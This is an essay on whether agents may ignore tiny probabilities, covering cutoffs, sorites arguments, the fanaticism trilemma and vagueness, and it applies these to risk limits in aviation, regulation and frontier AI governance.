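The post compares evidence to a ruler. A ruler marked only in centimetres may show that a board is between 10 and 11 cm wide but not whether it is 10.4 or 10.6 cm. Similarly, a forecaster's evidence may distinguish a 10 percent chance of rain from a 30 percent chance but not 11 percent from 12. The post argues that an agent may treat a tiny probability as zero when the evidence can't distinguish it from zero. The cutoff then depends on the evidence, so it differs between subjects. Particle physicists,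 whose measurements are very precise, would have a much lower cutoff than people forecasting the next century.

This is the best available answer to "why not ten times higher?", because it rests on something outside the agent's preferences. It also applies to the commenter's puzzle, since no evidence about a real hazard could distinguish 1/10^100 from 2/10^100, so an agent with this kind of cutoff would have no reason to treat them differently.

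The post concedes that some arbitrariness remains at the next step. If you are 75 percent confident that a probability is above 1 in 2 billion, you still have to decide whether that leaves enough doubt to round it down. The approach also doesn't help when the chances are known, as in the St. Petersburg game.

A harder problem is that evidence that can't distinguish a probability from zero also can't distinguish it from some larger value. Suppose an asteroid is approaching, and a missile's chance of diverting it is somewhere between zero and 1 in 900 million. If the missile costs c and success is worth b, launching is worthwhile when the chance exceeds c/b, which may lie anywhere in that range. Rethink Priorities thinks rounding down to zero would be reckless here, since wasting a missile is a much smaller mistake than losing humanity. Its best reply is that an agent may adopt any probability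 in the range for practical purposes, and should adopt a high one when underestimating the chance would be much worse than overestimating it.

But then the size of the stakes decides whether the agent rounds down, and a mugger can make the stakes as large as they like. To refuse, the agent has to find comparable dangers in paying, such as the chance that a second mugger will make a better offer to people who still have their wallets. Ignoring remote possibilities is reasonable when they count both for and against an action and nobody can estimate them. This justifies a policy for such cases, but it doesn't set a numerical cutoff.

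Even a well-founded number would leave part of the original problem, because, as Kosonen points out, no cutoff rules out all and only the objectionable choices. If the cutoff is just below 1 in 2 quadrillion, an agent with unbounded utilities will still give up any sure good for a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of something sufficiently better. That hardly seems more sensible than doing so at slightly longer odds.

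### Per day, per launch, per lifetime

Buffon's 1 in 10,000 is a risk per day. Someone who faces it every day for a year has a 3.6 percent chance of dying, which is high enough to justify making a will. The number looks negligible only because Buffon chose a short period. Every cutoff or limit that people use in practice has a unit that matters as much as the number.

"One in a million" is a common figure in regulation. As an annual risk of death, it adds up to about 1 in 14,000 over seventy years. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses it as a goal for lifetime cancer risk from hazardous air pollutants, which is about 1 in 70 million per year. International guidelines on impurities in medicines accept a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the EPA's goal but still stricter than one in a million per year.

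The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is the best known of these figures. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) restates it as one failure in 114,155 years of continuous flight. A fleet that always has 10,000 aircraft in the air would have about one such failure every eleven years at that rate.

The limit applies to each type of failure separately, and it is safe only because the regulators derived it from a limit on the total. According to their guidance, past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. The regulators therefore aimed for no more than one serious accident per 10 million flight hours from all system failures together. They assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failures, and divided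 the total by a hundred. If all hundred were exactly at the limit, our imaginary fleet would lose about nine aircraft a year.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* how the US regulator took the reverse step for rocket launches. It once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for flying debris, toxic release and blast, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, close to the old total of 90. A launch with a debris risk of 40 in a million and no other danger would have failed under the old rules but passes under the new one. The combined limit doesn't depend on how the hazards of a launch are divided, but it still applies per launch, so a hundred launches could each carry a risk of 100 in a million.

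The unit also includes who is at risk. Many regulators set one limit for the risk to an individual and another for events that kill many people at once. Kosonen's example of celebratory gunfire shows why they need both. Someone fires into the air over a crowd. Each person's chance of being hit is negligible, but the bullet will probably hit somebody.

For risks to individuals, many regulators have settled on a limit of 1 in a million per year, largely by copying one another. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability ranges from 1 in a million, in British rules for transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion, in Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels. "Why not ten times higher?" is a practical question when another country's limit may be 100,000 times higher. Copying another regulator's limit leaves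 open why that regulator chose it. Regulators could answer the question by comparing the costs and benefits of a stricter limit, but few seem to have done so systematically.

### Acceptable risk and ignored risk

Most of these numbers are risk limits rather than cutoffs. An activity may not go ahead if its risk is above the limit. A risk below the limit still counts, and cheap ways to reduce it may still be compulsory, whereas a risk below a cutoff doesn't count at all.

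The British ALARP framework ("as low as reasonably practicable") sets separate thresholds for unacceptable and negligible risks. In the version that Koessler and colleagues reproduce, a risk above 1 in 10,000 per year is unacceptable. Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing so would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A risk below 1 in a million is acceptable, but it is negligible only below 1 in 10 million. An operator who ignored every risk below 1 in 10,000 would ignore some that are nearly a thousand times larger than the threshold for negligible risk.

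Risk managers also use true cutoffs. In *de minimis* practice, they dismiss any risk below a set level and analyse only the rest. Smith describes two ways of setting the level. Some advocates propose one number for every context. Others compare the new risk with the background risk of everyday life, so a food additive would be negligible if it added little to the dangers people already face. Critics reply that background risks vary from place to place and that people don't always ignore them. Splitting a risk is a problem here too. In Smith's example, one house in 10,000 has asbestos in its walls, half of it blue and half brown. A homeowner with a cutoff of 1 in 15,000 may start drilling if they list the two colours separately, because each has a chance of only 1 in 20,000.

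### Risk limits for AI developers

Koessler and colleagues propose risk limits for companies that build the most capable AI systems. Such a limit might be that a system must add no more than a set number of percentage points to the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage. They contrast this with a capability threshold, a level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, that triggers extra safety measures.

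They want companies to use the two together. A company would first state how much risk is acceptable, then model how a system's abilities could lead to actual harm. It would use the model to set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would pass the limit without further safeguards. Day to day, the company would rely mainly on the threshold, because testing what a system can do is much more reliable than estimating the probability of a catastrophe. The risk limit would justify the threshold and help the company set it at the same level of danger for biology as for hacking.

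The paper lists serious difficulties: there are few past incidents to learn from, and a company that must stay below a number has a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to divide a scenario into steps and give each step to different assessors, so that none of them controls the result. The paper concludes that, for now, risk limits should inform decisions but not determine them.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that AI developers usually define the risk they will accept by a model's capabilities, not by the probability and severity of harm. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, and they could define these by either capabilities or estimates of risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues that capability thresholds such as "meaningful uplift" towards biological weapons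 identify the right danger but are too imprecise to enforce consistently.

OpenAI's framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the framework only 16 percent for setting a risk tolerance, because it doesn't state the highest probability of such harm it would accept. Without a probability, nobody can add one system's risk to another's.

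Laws and codes leave the same gap. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) tells companies to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk in terms of capabilities, but it makes risk estimates optional and sets no maximum probability. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that California's SB 53 requires developers to specify measurable thresholds for catastrophic risk, and that there are no widely agreed criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable.

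*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tries to turn the companies' different wordings into common quantitative limits. For misuse, it recommends expected harm as the unit. Analysts would choose representative scenarios, estimate the harm that would occur without AI, and use test scores to estimate how much a given system adds. Expected harms are easy to add up, because the total is the same whether or not the disasters would happen together. But a limit on expected harm alone treats a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths the same as one certain death. Regulators in other industries more often set several limits, with a lower permitted probability for larger disasters.

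Until companies adopt something like this, a capability threshold can work much like a per-item cutoff. A system just below the thresholds for biology, hacking and autonomy triggers none of the extra measures, whatever its combined risk.

### Six models under one limit

Suppose a regulator decides that no model may raise the annual probability of a biological attack that kills thousands by more than 1 in 10,000. It would accept a total rise of 2 in 10,000 from all models combined, but it sets no limit on the total. Six companies each release a model that they estimate raises the probability by 0.9 in 10,000. A seventh company asks to release one model that would raise it by 2 in 10,000, and the regulator refuses.

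If the six models help different attackers in different ways, the total rise is about 5.4 in 10,000, nearly three times what the regulator would accept. The regulator has stopped one risk of 2 in 10,000 but allowed six smaller ones that add up to more, which is the commenter's puzzle with larger numbers.

The total may be smaller if the models are interchangeable, so that an attacker who can't use one will use another. But this creates a new problem, because companies increasingly measure marginal risk, which is the difference a model makes compared with some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that they choose different baselines. The results depend heavily on that choice:

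| Six models | Baseline | Each company's estimate (in 10,000) | Total rise (in 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help different attackers | no such AI models | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| Each more dangerous than the last | the previous model | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| Interchangeable | no such AI models | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Interchangeable | the other five models | 0 | 0.9 |

The second row could describe one company that releases six models in succession, each adding less than the limit to the risk from the one before. The company could continue this sorites series until an attack was almost certain.

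In the last row, even a very strict limit does nothing. Suppose each model, if it were the only one, would raise the risk by 50 in 10,000. Any company can truthfully report that withdrawing its model would change nothing, because attackers would use the other five. Koessler and colleagues warn that if estimates include competitors' expected systems, each company could behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

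A joint limit would deal with all four rows if the regulator measured the total against a fixed baseline from before the first model. The regulator could give each of the six companies a share of 0.33 in 10,000, which would keep the total within 2 in 10,000 whether or not the risks were linked. The EU's AI Act takes a step in this direction by requiring that both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk of a high-risk system be acceptable. But that overall risk covers one system, not all the systems on the market.

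Dividing a joint limit raises other problems. When a seventh company arrives, equal shares fall to 0.29, and six models that previously complied now exceed their shares, although none of them has changed. If the regulator instead keeps the existing companies' shares unchanged, the newcomer gets nothing, even if its model is the safest and most useful of the seven. If shares go to models rather than companies, a developer can claim two shares by releasing one system as two narrower models.

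## Whether the line can be sharp, vague or gradual

Whatever number an agent chooses, some risks will fall just below it and others, almost equally probable, just above. The sorites objection turns this into an argument against having any number at all. It has two premises:

1. A risk of 1/10^100 does not deserve action.
2. If a risk of p does not deserve action, neither does a risk of p + 1/10^100.

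Applying the second premise once takes us from a probability of 1/10^100 to 2/10^100, the pair in the commenter's puzzle. After 10^100 − 1 applications, we reach a probability of 1 and conclude that even a certain disaster doesn't deserve action.

The series also runs downwards. A disaster that is certain to happen deserves action, and if a risk of p deserves action, so does a risk of p − 1/10^100. If we repeat this step enough times, it follows that a risk of 1/10^100 deserves action, and after one more step, that even an impossible disaster does.

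Both series depend on the tolerance principle. If disasters that are sure to happen deserve action and impossible ones don't, the principle can't be true without exception. The puzzle is why every instance of it looks true. Smaller steps answer a defender of cutoffs who might object that the first step upwards isn't trivial because it doubles the risk. If each step raises the risk by only 0.1% of its current value, it takes about 230,000 steps to get from 1/10^100 to certainty, and none of them looks important.

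Nicholas Smith used tolerance to argue for ignoring small probabilities. He argued that any decision rule has to leave a margin of error, because people have limited time and can't work with perfectly precise probabilities. If the rule lets people ignore outcomes with probability zero, a margin of ε lets them also ignore outcomes with probability below ε. Wilkinson replies that this new rule needs a margin too, and repeating the step raises the cutoff to 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually 1. Some rules therefore have to be exact. Wilkinson thinks zero is a natural place for an exact rule, because the impossible differs in kind from the possible. This defeats the argument from tolerance to a cutoff, although a defender can still support a cutoff on other grounds, such as the need to refuse the mugger.

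### Trading probability for a larger prize

Beckstead and Thomas base their trilemma on a story about a devil who offers extra life. You are on your deathbed with a ticket from God for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999². Each further swap also multiplies the prize by ten and cuts its probability by 0.1 percent. After 50,000 swaps, your ticket has about a 1 in 5 × 10^21 chance of giving you 10^50,000 years, and you die that night. Another 180,000 swaps would reduce the probability to about 1/10^100.

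Each swap looks like an improvement, but the last ticket looks much worse than the first. Philosophers have built similar series by trading the quality of a life against its length, and one might hope to find a natural break in those series. Beckstead and Thomas think probability makes the problem clearer because its scale has no natural boundary between high and low.

In "A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values", Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of how to weigh probabilities against payoffs must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. Recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism. A timid theory sometimes refuses to accept a slightly lower probability in exchange for a larger payoff, however large. More exactly, however strictly we define "almost equal", there is a payoff x and two almost equal probabilities such that no payoff at the lower probability is better than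 x at the higher one. A non-transitive theory sometimes ranks A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

The trilemma follows from a sequence of gambles that starts with any sure payoff. If a theory isn't timid, a large enough increase in the payoff can always make up for a slight cut in its probability. Each gamble can therefore have a slightly lower probability and a large enough payoff to be better than the one before. After a finite number of steps, the probability is as close to zero as we like. If the theory is also transitive, the last gamble is better than the sure payoff, so the theory is reckless.

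The definition of timidity prevents the permitted cuts from shrinking so fast that the series approaches some probability without ever passing it. Under any standard of "almost equal", some interval around that probability must count as close to it, so one cut can reach the probability and the next can go below it.

A cutoff is a strong form of timidity. An agent with bounded utility refuses the devil's later offers because extra years have stopped adding much value, whereas an agent with a cutoff refuses once the probability falls below a particular level, whatever the prizes are. Cutoffs give even stranger results for harms. An agent with a cutoff of 1.5/10^100 would rather run a 1.49/10^100 risk of the end of all life than a 1.51/10^100 risk of a mosquito bite, because it ignores any risk below the cutoff.

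Wilkinson objects that a cutoff makes an agent absurdly sensitive to small differences in probability. If the cutoff lies between 1.49/10^100 and 1.51/10^100, the agent prefers a trivial prize at 1.51/10^100 to an enormous one at 1.49/10^100. Yet the enormous prize is almost the same gamble at either probability, and the trivial prize at 1.51/10^100 is almost the same as nothing. The agent gives up almost the whole prize to avoid a tiny drop in probability. It also has to know which side of the cutoff each probability is on, which nobody can know about a real hazard. A fanatic has to be careful near zero too, but for any particular prize there is usually some probability low enough to ignore without changing the choice, whereas no finite degree of precision is always enough near a cutoff.

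Beckstead and Thomas also show that timidity goes wrong when the extra prize is far more likely than the loss. Suppose a raffle ticket has a 10 percent chance of winning, and a win saves 1,000 lives. Someone offers to change the raffle so that 99 percent of wins save 10,000 lives and the other 1 percent save 999. An agent that uses stochastic discounting with a cutoff of 10 percent turns down this seemingly excellent offer. The chance of saving 10,000 lives is now 9.9 percent, so the agent ignores everything beyond the 999th life and counts the change as the loss of one life. Suppose the change is repeated a thousand times, with the larger prize growing tenfold and the smaller one falling by one life each time. The result is a 9.9 percent chance of saving a vast number of people and no chance of saving anyone otherwise. If every change was an improvement, a large enough prize has made up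 for a 1 percent cut in the probability of success, which a timid theory says is impossible.

Giving up transitivity would allow an agent to prefer each of the devil's tickets to the one before and still prefer the first to the last. But if all the tickets were on offer at once, it would find each one worse than some other, and it couldn't use its preferences to choose between them. Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, argues that we have very strong independent reason to reject the sets of claims that conflict with transitivity in series like this. If so, the conflict is not a strong reason to give up transitivity.

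### What to do near the line

Some philosophers, most famously Timothy Williamson, hold that vague words have exact boundaries that we can't discover. On this view, a heap needs some exact minimum number of grains. If the same is true of risk, the second premise of the sorites argument is false at exactly one step, and we can't find out which.

This preserves ordinary logic, but it is harder to believe about risks than about heaps. The boundary of "heap" could depend in some complicated way on how people use the word, but whether a risk deserves action doesn't seem to. It is therefore unclear what would make 1.5/10^100 the right cutoff instead of 1.6/10^100.

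An agent that accepts a hidden cutoff could discount each risk according to its confidence that the risk is above the cutoff. If it is 30 percent confident of this, it would count the risk at 30 percent of its probability. But it would then ignore a risk completely only if it were certain that the risk was below the cutoff. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if an agent handles uncertainty about values in this way, by maximising expected utility, any confidence at all in a reckless theory makes the agent reckless too. The agent could instead act on the cutoff it finds most credible, but it would then be using a sharp cutoff whose location it knows.

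Supervaluationists hold that a vague word has many acceptable boundaries, and that a statement is true only if it is true on all of them. "Some step makes the difference" is true because every acceptable boundary puts the line somewhere. But different boundaries put it in different places, so there is no particular step of which it is true to say that it makes the difference. On this view, the tolerance principle, which says that no single small step makes the difference, is false even though nobody can identify a step that violates it.

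Barrett uses vagueness to defend moderation, without choosing a theory of vagueness. The argument from the devil's tickets depends on the assumption that a large enough prize can make up for any slight loss of probability. Barrett accepts this only when the probability is non-negligible both before and after the loss. The series of tickets then leads to fanaticism only if no slight loss ever turns a non-negligible probability into a negligible one, which is a sorites premise. A familiar sorites argument concludes that nobody is bald, because losing one hair never makes anyone bald. Philosophers agree that this argument fails but disagree about why. Barrett thinks we can likewise say that the tickets argument fails without settling why.

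A vague cutoff also fits what most people think about the offers. They think a slightly smaller chance of a far bigger prize is better when both chances are clearly worth taking seriously. But they don't think a clearly negligible chance of a prize, however large, is better than a decent chance of a smaller one. Barrett finds Condorcet's exact cutoff of 1 in 144,768 ridiculous, and compares the cutoff to how long a parent may look away from a child before becoming negligent, which surely isn't an exact number of seconds.

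Thomas (2021) similarly argues, in *Are spectrum arguments defused by vagueness?*, that at least some arguments like the devil's series arise from vagueness, and that vagueness might often be the most natural diagnosis. Thomas holds this even though the devil's series compares gambles using the transitive relation "better than", and so doesn't have the same form as the argument about the heap.

This is a good answer to the complaint that any exact location for the line would be arbitrary, but a weaker one to Wilkinson, who objects to the size of the jump. Nothing important changes when a heap loses the grain that stops it being a heap. At any acceptable cutoff, though, the amount an agent should give up can jump by billions of units, and the jump is just as large if there is no fact about where it comes. Barrett thinks vagueness is worth accepting to avoid fanaticism, but an agent with a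 vague cutoff has to accept the jump as well.

An agent with a vague cutoff also needs a way to act in the borderline zone. Suppose every cutoff from 0.5/10^100 to 2.5/10^100 is acceptable. The agent should take seriously any risk above the zone and may ignore any risk below it. If it may do either with a risk inside the zone, it may remove a 1/10^100 risk today and ignore a 2/10^100 risk of an equally bad outcome tomorrow, even if removing the second would take no more effort. Each choice is acceptable by itself, but no single cutoff allows both. To avoid this, the agent has to pick a line inside the zone and keep to it. That line will be sharp and somewhat arbitrary, and another agent can pick a different one without making a mistake.

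The limits of the zone of acceptable cutoffs may themselves be sharp or vague. If they are sharp, so that 0.5/10^100 is exactly the lowest acceptable cutoff, the agent has replaced one sharp line with two. If they are vague, the zone has its own borderline cases, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness. The agent can avoid this difficulty in practice by picking a cutoff well inside the zone.

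The cutoff for tiny probabilities could depend on context, just as whether a man six feet tall counts as tall depends on whether we compare him with the general population or with professional basketball players. *In Defense of Timidity* applies this idea by proposing a range threshold. In its example, the default cutoff is one in a trillion, but an agent can move it anywhere between one in a billion and one in a quadrillion to suit the options it is comparing. The agent always counts chances above that range and always discounts chances below it.

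The paper gives three rules for doing this. The agent can move the cutoff to include a chance inside the range if that chance has a much higher expected value than the alternative. It can also move the cutoff to treat two similar prizes with almost equal probabilities the same way. It should discount prizes that are negligible in themselves, such as avoiding a mosquito bite. These rules handle Wilkinson's comparison when the probabilities are close to the default cutoff, because the agent moves the cutoff slightly, counts the enormous prize and prefers it to avoiding the bite.

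But the same problem returns at the bottom of the range, where one in a quadrillion works like a sharp cutoff for very large prizes. Suppose an agent can either save one life for certain or take a gamble that might save 10^100 lives. If the gamble's chance of success is 1.001 in a quadrillion, it is inside the range and has a much higher expected value, so the agent can take it. If the chance is 0.999 in a quadrillion, no rule allows the gamble, so the agent saves the one life. *In Defense of Timidity* defends rejecting chances outside the range by saying that they are much lower, but a chance just outside is barely lower than one just inside.

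A movable cutoff partly solves the commenter's puzzle. Suppose the default cutoff is 1.5/10^100 and the agent can move it within a range that includes both 1/10^100 and 2/10^100. If the agent meets a risk of each size together, and the harms are similar, it can move the cutoff to count both or ignore both. If it meets them on different days, it doesn't compare them and has no reason to move the cutoff, so it acts on the larger risk and ignores the smaller, as it would with a fixed cutoff.

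### Losses too small to be borderline

Vagueness helps only if one of the steps falls in the borderline zone. In Tarsney's circle of trades, the risk at every step can be clearly negligible. The agent accepts many small, sure gains, each with a tiny chance of a much larger loss, and ends up no better off. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* constructs a discounting rule that accepts every one of these trades, to show what never letting tiny probabilities determine a choice would involve.

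Under this rule, called quantile discounting, the agent ranks each option's possible results from worst to best and compares the options at each percentile, for example median with median. If one option is better at almost every percentile and worse only over a range no wider than the cutoff, the agent prefers it, however much worse it is in that range.

Suppose the chance of human extinction is 50 percent, and a donation would lower it by one part in a trillion. The donation changes the result over only a trillionth of the ranking, while giving the money to people in poverty makes things slightly better over the rest. An agent with a cutoff above one in a trillion therefore gives to people in poverty. Under tail discounting, the donation's effect on extinction risk would count in full.

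A small example shows the problem with this rule. A wheel has four equally likely sectors, and the agent ignores any disadvantage that covers no more than a quarter of the ranking:

| Option | Sector 1 | Sector 2 | Sector 3 | Sector 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Moving down one row gains one unit in three sectors and loses four in the other. The agent ignores the loss each time, so it prefers B to A, C to B, D to C and E to D. But E is worse than A in every sector, so the agent also prefers A to E.

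A vague cutoff doesn't prevent this circle. If the acceptable cutoffs run from 0.5/10^100 to 2.5/10^100, every loss on a wheel with 10^101 sectors is clearly negligible under all of them. Barrett accepts that vagueness can't protect an agent from every series of trades if the agent judges each trade by the difference it makes to what it already has.

Tarsney's preferred solution lets the agent leave some options unranked and remember its choices. At first, the agent in the example prefers A to E and has no other preferences. As it swaps A for B, then B for C, then C for D, it commits itself each time to treating the new option as at least as good as the old one. It is then committed to treating D as at least as good as A, which it prefers to E, so it refuses to swap D for E. It has behaved like an agent that ignores small probabilities for as long as it consistently could. Where it stops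 depends on where it started and what it has accepted, not on any special probability. Tarsney allows that going as far as D might be unreasonable, since D is worth less on average than A, but doesn't think it is obviously irrational.

### Refusing to give a formula

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool*, says that Beckstead and Thomas overlooked a fourth option, which is to reject formal approaches to decisions involving tiny probabilities. Schwitzgebel regards decision theory as a model, and models distort what they represent. Physicists successfully use quantum mechanics and general relativity without having reconciled them, and people made rational choices for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone wrote down an expected utility formula. Schwitzgebel thinks the formula stops working when probabilities fall below some vague threshold,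 and that we can then disregard its results. He says an exact threshold is one of the things we can't have.

This differs from setting tiny probabilities to zero and continuing to calculate. An agent that does that still follows a formula, and the formula makes it prefer a trivial benefit with a probability just above the cutoff to an enormous benefit with a probability just below it. Schwitzgebel's agent can reject that result too.

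In the comments, the philosopher Richard Chappell objects that the problem arises even without a formal theory. If a person is disposed to respond in some way to every one of the devil's offers, those responses will be reckless, timid or non-transitive. If there is no right response, then our standards for what we ought to do have failed along with the formulas.

Schwitzgebel replies that it is reasonable not to commit in advance. Someone who really met the devil would have to rethink much of what they believed about the world. They might also wonder whether a person who lived for 10^500 years would still be the same person in any sense that matters, or whether years of life simply add up in value.

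I find no trouble with this as advice to someone on their deathbed.

It is less useful to anyone who has to write a rule in advance, such as a regulator setting a limit for catastrophic failures. Either the rule covers a case, and Chappell's point applies, or it leaves the case for someone to judge when it arises.

### Weights that fade with probability

Another response to the sorites argument is that statements can be partly true. As a risk becomes more likely, "this risk deserves action" could become gradually truer, from completely false at 1/10^100 to completely true at certainty. Each of the 230,000 steps then falls short of complete truth by about 1/230,000 on average. These shortfalls add up, so steps that all look true can lead to a false conclusion.

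Critics object to how theories with degrees of truth treat compound statements. If it is half true that a risk deserves action, it is also half true that it doesn't. The usual rule for "and" then makes "it does and it doesn't" half true as well, though it sounds like a plain contradiction. Nicholas Smith defends these theories against such objections in *Undead argument* (2017).

Even if the theory is right, an agent can't half fasten a seat belt. It can, however, give a risk part of its full weight when deciding how much to spend on removing it. *In Defense of Timidity* proposes something similar. It replaces the sudden jump at the cutoff with a smooth curve that rises from 0 at the bottom of a range to 1 at the top, and multiplies the value of each prospect by the height of the curve. One such curve is

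S(x) = 10x³ − 15x⁴ + 6x⁵

where x is the distance across the range, from 0 to 1.

The paper introduces the curve to satisfy the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. If an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, the axiom requires it to prefer some mixture of X and Z to Y, and to prefer Y to some other mixture of X and Z. A sharp cutoff violates this axiom. If X is a prize whose probability is exactly at the cutoff, mixing in any amount of Z lowers that probability below the cutoff, and the agent then ignores the prize.

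A smooth curve doesn't necessarily solve the commenter's puzzle. For example, the range could run from 0.5 to 2.5, in units of 1/10^100. A risk of 1 is then a quarter of the way across, where the curve's height is about 0.10, so six such risks have a total weight of about 0.62. A risk of 2 is three quarters of the way across, where the height is about 0.90, so its weight is about 1.79. The agent still gives more weight to the single risk than to the six.

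A more gradual weight does better:

w(p) = p²/(p + t), with t = 2/10^100

A gradual discount can multiply each probability p by p/(p + t). This fraction is one half when p equals t, close to 1 when p is much larger than t, and close to 0 when p is much smaller. An agent unsure where a hidden cutoff lies would use the same weights if its confidence that the cutoff was below p were p/(p + t).

The table compares this weight with a sharp per-item cutoff of 1.5. The risks are mutually exclusive and the harms are equally bad:

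| Risks | Total probability | Weight with a sharp cutoff | Gradual weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Six of 1 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Two of 3 | 6 | 6 | 3.6 |
| One of 6 | 6 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Sixty of 0.1 | 6 | 0 | 0.29 |

The six risks now count for twice as much as the single one. If each harm is a loss of 10^100 units, the agent will give up 1.5 units to remove all six, which it refused to do with the sharp cutoff. No small change in probability now makes the agent switch from ignoring a risk to counting it in full.

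But splitting a risk still makes it count for less. One risk of 6 has a weight of 4.5, while six risks of 1 have a total weight of 2. In general, a risk of total size P divided into n equal parts has a total weight of P²/(P + nt), which approaches zero as n grows. Divided into sixty parts, the risk of 6 has a total weight of only 0.29, and the agent no longer gives up 1.5 units to remove it. The commenter's pattern also returns with smaller pieces. Thirty risks of 0.1 are together more probable than one risk of 2, but they have about a seventh of its weight.

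No other choice of curve avoids this if the agent weighs each possibility separately and adds up the results. For splitting and merging to make no difference, the weight of a whole risk has to equal the total weight of its parts:

w(a + b) = w(a) + w(b)

If a certainty is divided into ten equal parts, each part must have a tenth of the certainty's weight, so a risk of three tenths must have three tenths of that weight. The same reasoning covers every fraction. Since weights can't be negative, a larger risk never weighs less than a smaller one, which also fixes the weights of probabilities that aren't fractions. So the weight must be w(p) = kp for some constant k. If k is above zero, multiplying every probability by it leaves the agent's choices unchanged, so the agent chooses exactly as an expected-utility maximiser would.

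An agent might require only that splitting a risk never lower its total weight, while allowing merging to lower it. Each of n equal parts would still need at least 1/n of the weight of the whole, but discounting gives small risks less than this proportional share.

This result produces a sorites series that doesn't use the tolerance principle, the claim that small differences never matter. Suppose an agent gives zero weight to a risk of 1/10^100 and also wants a risk's total weight to stay the same when the risk is split into parts. A risk of 2/10^100 consists of two such risks, so its weight is 0 + 0. Each further risk of 1/10^100 adds another zero, so even a certain disaster, which consists of 10^100 such risks, has no weight. Vagueness can't stop this series, because each step follows from adding up the parts. The agent has to either give the tiny risk some weight or stop weighing each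 possibility separately.

An agent can apply the gradual weight to ranked outcomes, as in stochastic discounting, instead of weighing each outcome separately. It then weighs the chance of a harm at least as bad as the mildest. That chance is 6 however finely someone divides the harm into similar ones, so the weight stays at about 4.5. This is a form of the risk-weighted theory that Beckstead and Thomas compare with tail discounting. They point out that the theory is still reckless if utility has no upper limit. A chance p of a prize with utility u is worth w(p) × u, which grows without limit as u does.

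Under the gradual weight, a St. Petersburg game with prizes in days of life is worth about 331 days instead of infinitely many, because the weights shrink faster than the prizes grow. The weight makes the mugger's task harder but not impossible. If a threat has a probability of 1/10^110, the mugger has to promise about 20 billion times as much harm as would move an expected-utility maximiser, but can always name a larger number. To refuse whatever the mugger says, the agent has to give some probabilities above zero no weight. Even on a smooth curve, the weight then has to rise from zero at some probability, where the agent goes from ignoring every prize to counting a large enough one.

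## Testing the rule for exploitation and blind spots

Before adopting a rule that gives some possibilities no weight, we can check how an agent following it handles the risks the rule ignores, and whether someone who knows the rule could take the agent's money.

### Blind spots below the cutoff

Barrington imagines a doctor about to vaccinate a patient. One dose in 100 million is defective and will kill. The doctor ignores risks below 1 in 500,000, including this one. Adding a certain chemical turns the vaccine bright pink and makes it a hundred times deadlier. The pink dose's risk of 1 in a million is still below the cutoff, so the doctor sees no reason to prefer the clear dose.

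An agent that breaks ties by full expected utility would choose the clear dose, so a better test makes that dose cost one cent more. If a life is worth $10 million, the extra safety is worth about $9.90, but the price difference breaks the tie and the doctor injects the pink dose. An agent fails this test if it won't pay one cent for safety worth nearly a thousand times as much.

Tail discounting passes this test if the patient also has, say, a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying that day from something else, but only because that other risk moves the vaccine's risk out of the tail.

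The doctor could instead move the cutoff to 1 in 50 million, between the two risks, so that only the pink dose's risk counts. Barrington replies by adding a blue vaccine with a risk of 1 in a billion. To prefer blue to clear, the doctor has to lower the cutoff again so that the clear dose's risk counts too. Barrington's doctor has an absolute duty not to kill patients, so any risk that counts rules a dose out. The doctor preferred the clear dose to no vaccination before the blue vaccine was added, but now prefers no vaccination, although neither option has changed.

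Another test keeps the probability fixed and makes the harm worse. Suppose you have a 1 in 10 million chance of hitting someone on your drive to work, and you ignore it. In Barrington's example, your car contains a device that will set off the world's nuclear weapons if you hit anyone. If that would kill all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths from the drive is 800. An agent that ignores probabilities this small would still drive, even if the train cost only a cent more.

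This is hard to repair, because an agent that refuses the mugger at every price also has to ignore how many people the threat would kill. The best reply uses Rethink Priorities' distinction between small chances that we know and small probabilities that we assign out of ignorance. We can use accident records to tell a chance of 1 in 10 million from zero, but no records let us do this for the mugger's threat. An agent that rounds down only when it can't tell a probability from zero on its evidence could leave the car at home and still refuse the mugger.

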